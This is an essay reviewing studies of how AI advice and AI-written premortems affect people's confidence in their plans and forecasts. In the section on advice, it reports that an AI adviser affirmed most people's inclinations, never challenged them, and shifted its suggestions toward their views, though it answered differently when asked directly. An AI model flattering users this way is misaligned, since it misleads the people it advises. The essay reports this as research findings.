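An assistant's premortem supplies reasons a plan might fail, and researchers were comparing supplied reasons with self-written ones long before ChatGPT. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) investigated whether people are overconfident because they look for evidence that supports their chosen answer and disregard the rest. If so, it might not matter who points out the evidence against it.

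Allwood and Granhag (1996), in *The Effects of Arguments on Realism in Confidence Judgments*, used general knowledge questions to test whether arguments make people's confidence more realistic. People chose an answer, then either wrote arguments against it, read arguments against it or did neither, and rated their confidence. They considered the supplied arguments stronger than their own, but their confidence was equally realistic in all three cases. In another experiment, which used only supplied arguments, the one statistically clear effect was an increase in overconfidence in one of the four conditions.

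Reading did much better than writing in an experiment on a different problem, the persistence of beliefs after the evidence for them is retracted. Siebert and Siebert (2023), in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, gave 366 people an invented study that portrayed risk-taking firefighters as better at their job, then told them it was invented. The researchers took the 251 people who still believed the claim to some extent and compared ways of undoing the belief, using a 7-point scale.

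| What people did after the retraction | Final opinion compared with their opinion at the start |
|---|---|
| Filler task | 1.19 points higher |
| Wrote at least three counterarguments | 0.78 higher |
| Read three counterarguments | 0.12 lower |

Participants' false belief fell by about a third when they wrote counterarguments themselves, and disappeared when they read ones written by the researchers. The simplest explanation is that the researchers' arguments were better than the participants' own. The readers were also told to think of further arguments, so they weren't entirely passive. If the quality of the arguments explains the difference, a strong model could have the same advantage over a tired planner.

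However, hardly anyone has a personal stake in what makes a good firefighter, while lawyers have a large one in their own cases. *Insightful or Wishful* (2010) reports that having some lawyers write down why they might not achieve their goals in a case did not improve their calibration. This is discouraging for premortems in general, since these were professionals who were forecasting real outcomes and had come up with the reasons themselves.

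These experiments give little support to the prediction, from the theory in favour of planner-written reasons, that an assistant's list would move users less than one they wrote themselves. Allwood and Granhag found no difference, and in the firefighter experiment supplied reasons moved people much more than reasons they wrote. It may matter more whether the belief concerns the reader's own prospects, as in the tax-return experiments, where pessimistic stories swayed readers but not writers. Nobody seems to have compared written and supplied reasons for the failure of someone's own plan, so the exam user can't assume that writing the list would correct their confidence, or that reading one wouldn't.

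### Model answers that raise confidence too far

Another difficulty is that people may become surer simply because they have consulted an AI model. Sun and colleagues had people answer yes-or-no reasoning questions and state how likely they were to be right. Without help, people got 66% right and expected to get 70%, so they were overconfident by only four points.

In a second experiment, participants answered and then had a chance to revise. Before revising, some saw the answer chosen by GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, some also saw the model's confidence, and a control group saw neither. Seeing the model's answer raised people's accuracy by 5.6 to 7 percentage points. But their confidence rose more, so overconfidence increased by 4.2 points when they saw only the answer and by 7.6 points when they also saw the model's confidence.

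Some increase in confidence was reasonable because the answers had improved, but people didn't allow enough for the model's mistakes. When a model's confidence in its answer was 80% to 90%, which was low for these models, the answer made people more overconfident without making them more accurate.

The effects came almost entirely from people who had been unsure. People with above-average confidence in their answer, whom Sun and colleagues call "immovable", showed no change in accuracy or overconfidence. If planners behave the same way, an assistant's premortem will have the least effect on the user who is 90% sure of passing, even though that user may need it most.

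Sun and colleagues also work out when better answers could leave people worse off. They assume that people invest more when they are surer of success, and that each extra unit of investment costs more than the last. Overconfident people then invest too much, and help from a model can increase the excess by enough to cancel the benefit of being right more often. The exam user faces a similar choice when deciding whether to pay the fee or turn down other work. A slightly better schedule could leave them worse off if it makes them confident enough to give up their fallback.

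The experiment used models from 2024 and short questions with known answers. More importantly, participants saw an answer, whereas a premortem is a set of objections. Objections might lower confidence, at least until the assistant presents a revised schedule, which again resembles an answer.

### Advice that people trust but may not follow

A user who discusses a plan with an assistant without asking for a premortem will probably hear very little disagreement. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision in a live chat, either with ChatGPT-5.5 or with another participant, and others answered without discussing it. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

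Participants rated the AI advisers as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, with differences of about 0.9 standard deviations. They also rated the AI advisers as more sycophantic, and in the transcripts 87% of them affirmed what the person was inclined to do, compared with 47% of the human advisers. Human advisers almost never challenged the person outright, and the AI advisers never did. People who found their adviser more agreeable also tended to find it less manipulative.

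The donations hardly reflected this. They averaged £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. A modest effect is still possible, because the results are compatible with AI advice doing anything from lowering donations by about £10 to raising them by about £1, compared with no advice.

The donations were similar partly because the advice was similar. When advisers named an amount, the AI suggested £36.70 on average and the humans £35.90. But when the researchers asked the model directly what to do with the £97, it gave everything to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, its advice moved towards the views of the person it was advising. A planning assistant might similarly rate a study plan poorly when given only the schedule, but approve it once the user says how much they want to qualify.

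These conversations lacked the disagreement that a premortem prompt asks for, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to a premortem. There is also no correct amount to donate, so people who ignored the advice weren't making a mistake. But the experiment does suggest that if researchers asked users whether an assistant's premortem was convincing, a high score would be weak evidence that anyone had changed their plan.

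### A broader view without a better forecast

The 348 participants in *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, all with experience of business strategy decisions, did something more like a premortem, because they listed pros and cons for two Kickstarter projects after watching the pitch videos. They then weighted these points and predicted which project would do better. One project, a water filter bottle, raised its money, arrived on time and went on sale elsewhere. The other, a charging and storage device, failed in all three respects. About half the participants could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o, and about half had a time limit.

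Without a time limit, the chatbot raised the number of categories of considerations on people's lists from 4.1 to 9.4. It drew attention to things like costs and competitors, which people working alone tended to neglect in favour of what customers would like. But the forecasts did not clearly improve. With no time limit, 66% of chatbot users chose the right project, compared with 62% of people working alone. With a time limit, the figures were 65% and 54%.

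"No significant change" is a cautious reading of those numbers. With the two time conditions combined, 65% of chatbot users and 58% of other participants were right. That difference is compatible with anything from a loss of about 3 percentage points to a gain of about 18. Everyone also judged the same pair of projects, so the experiment tested foresight with only one question. It is weaker evidence that chatbots don't help than that a longer and more varied list doesn't guarantee a better forecast.

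The chatbot's side effects may matter more to someone with an eighteen-month plan. Chatbot users felt less ownership of their lists and more overloaded with information, whether or not they had a time limit. They remembered fewer of their own points than people who had worked alone, and even fewer of the chatbot's. These effects appeared within one session, whereas the exam user would need to remember the reasons for months. That is a reason to keep only two or three of them and put those in the calendar.

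### False reassurance and undue discouragement

Users might skim an assistant's premortem and wrongly feel that the plan has passed a test, or a fluent account of failure might put them off a sound plan.

There is more evidence for false reassurance. In *JumpStarter* (2024), people planned personal projects with ChatGPT and with a tool that breaks goals into smaller tasks. Their confidence in taking the next steps averaged 5.6 with the tool and 3.9 with ChatGPT. One participant liked being able to break tasks down further, "so I don't feel like I miss anything". With ChatGPT, participants kept feeling they might have missed something important. The extra confidence may have been justified, because the tool's next steps were more personal and easier to act on. But a plan can feel complete and still have gaps, so the doubt participants felt with ChatGPT could have been more accurate.

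In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), participants planned events and could ask an AI for advice. Those who asked covered 55% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 27% for those who declined, but they were less likely to include a piece of information that the AI's answer had left out. Those who declined also had some insight into how accurate their own plans were, and seeing the AI's answer seemed to disrupt this insight.

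People chose whether to ask, so those who declined may have been more careful to begin with. Still, we would expect this pattern if readers assume that a long answer is complete. Suppose the assistant's premortem covers overtime, late modules and weak topics but omits the registration deadline. The exam user now has a better list than they would have written alone, but may be less likely to notice the omission, which could make the whole plan fail.

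Other findings are consistent with this. Sun and colleagues measured unjustified confidence directly, one of Wang and Liu's interviewees took ChatGPT's answers as confirmation, and confidence in the flu plan rebounded once students had written solutions. But none of these studies had people read a premortem written by an AI model, and a text about failure should reassure people less than a plan or an answer does.

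There is less evidence of undue discouragement, and most of it comes from people working without AI. Premortems lower confidence, and nothing in the trials indicates that good plans are an exception. People who read pessimistic stories about tax returns became too pessimistic, but they were making predictions about strangers.

In the goal-setting experiment, using a chatbot may have discouraged people. Intention to act was lowest among those who used the chatbot with every feature, about half a standard deviation below the group that received two fixed messages. That chatbot never described failure, so pessimism can't be the reason. Participants may have been tired of its questions, or they may have answered more honestly because it is harder to commit to studying at the kitchen table at seven on Tuesday than to "study more". The researchers didn't follow up to see who acted, so the lower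 ratings could reflect either less motivation or more realism.

Gandhi's participants were less confident after a premortem but no less likely to act. This is mildly reassuring, although they could choose only from small actions.

Discouragement is also harder to detect than false reassurance. A falsely reassured user goes ahead and eventually misses the deadline or fails the exam. Someone who gives up a sound plan after reading about how it might fail never sits the exam, so there is no result to compare with their lowered expectations. Suppose 100 people with good plans read a premortem, ten give up, and the other 90 pass at the usual rate. A study that follows only those who sat the exam would find no harm.
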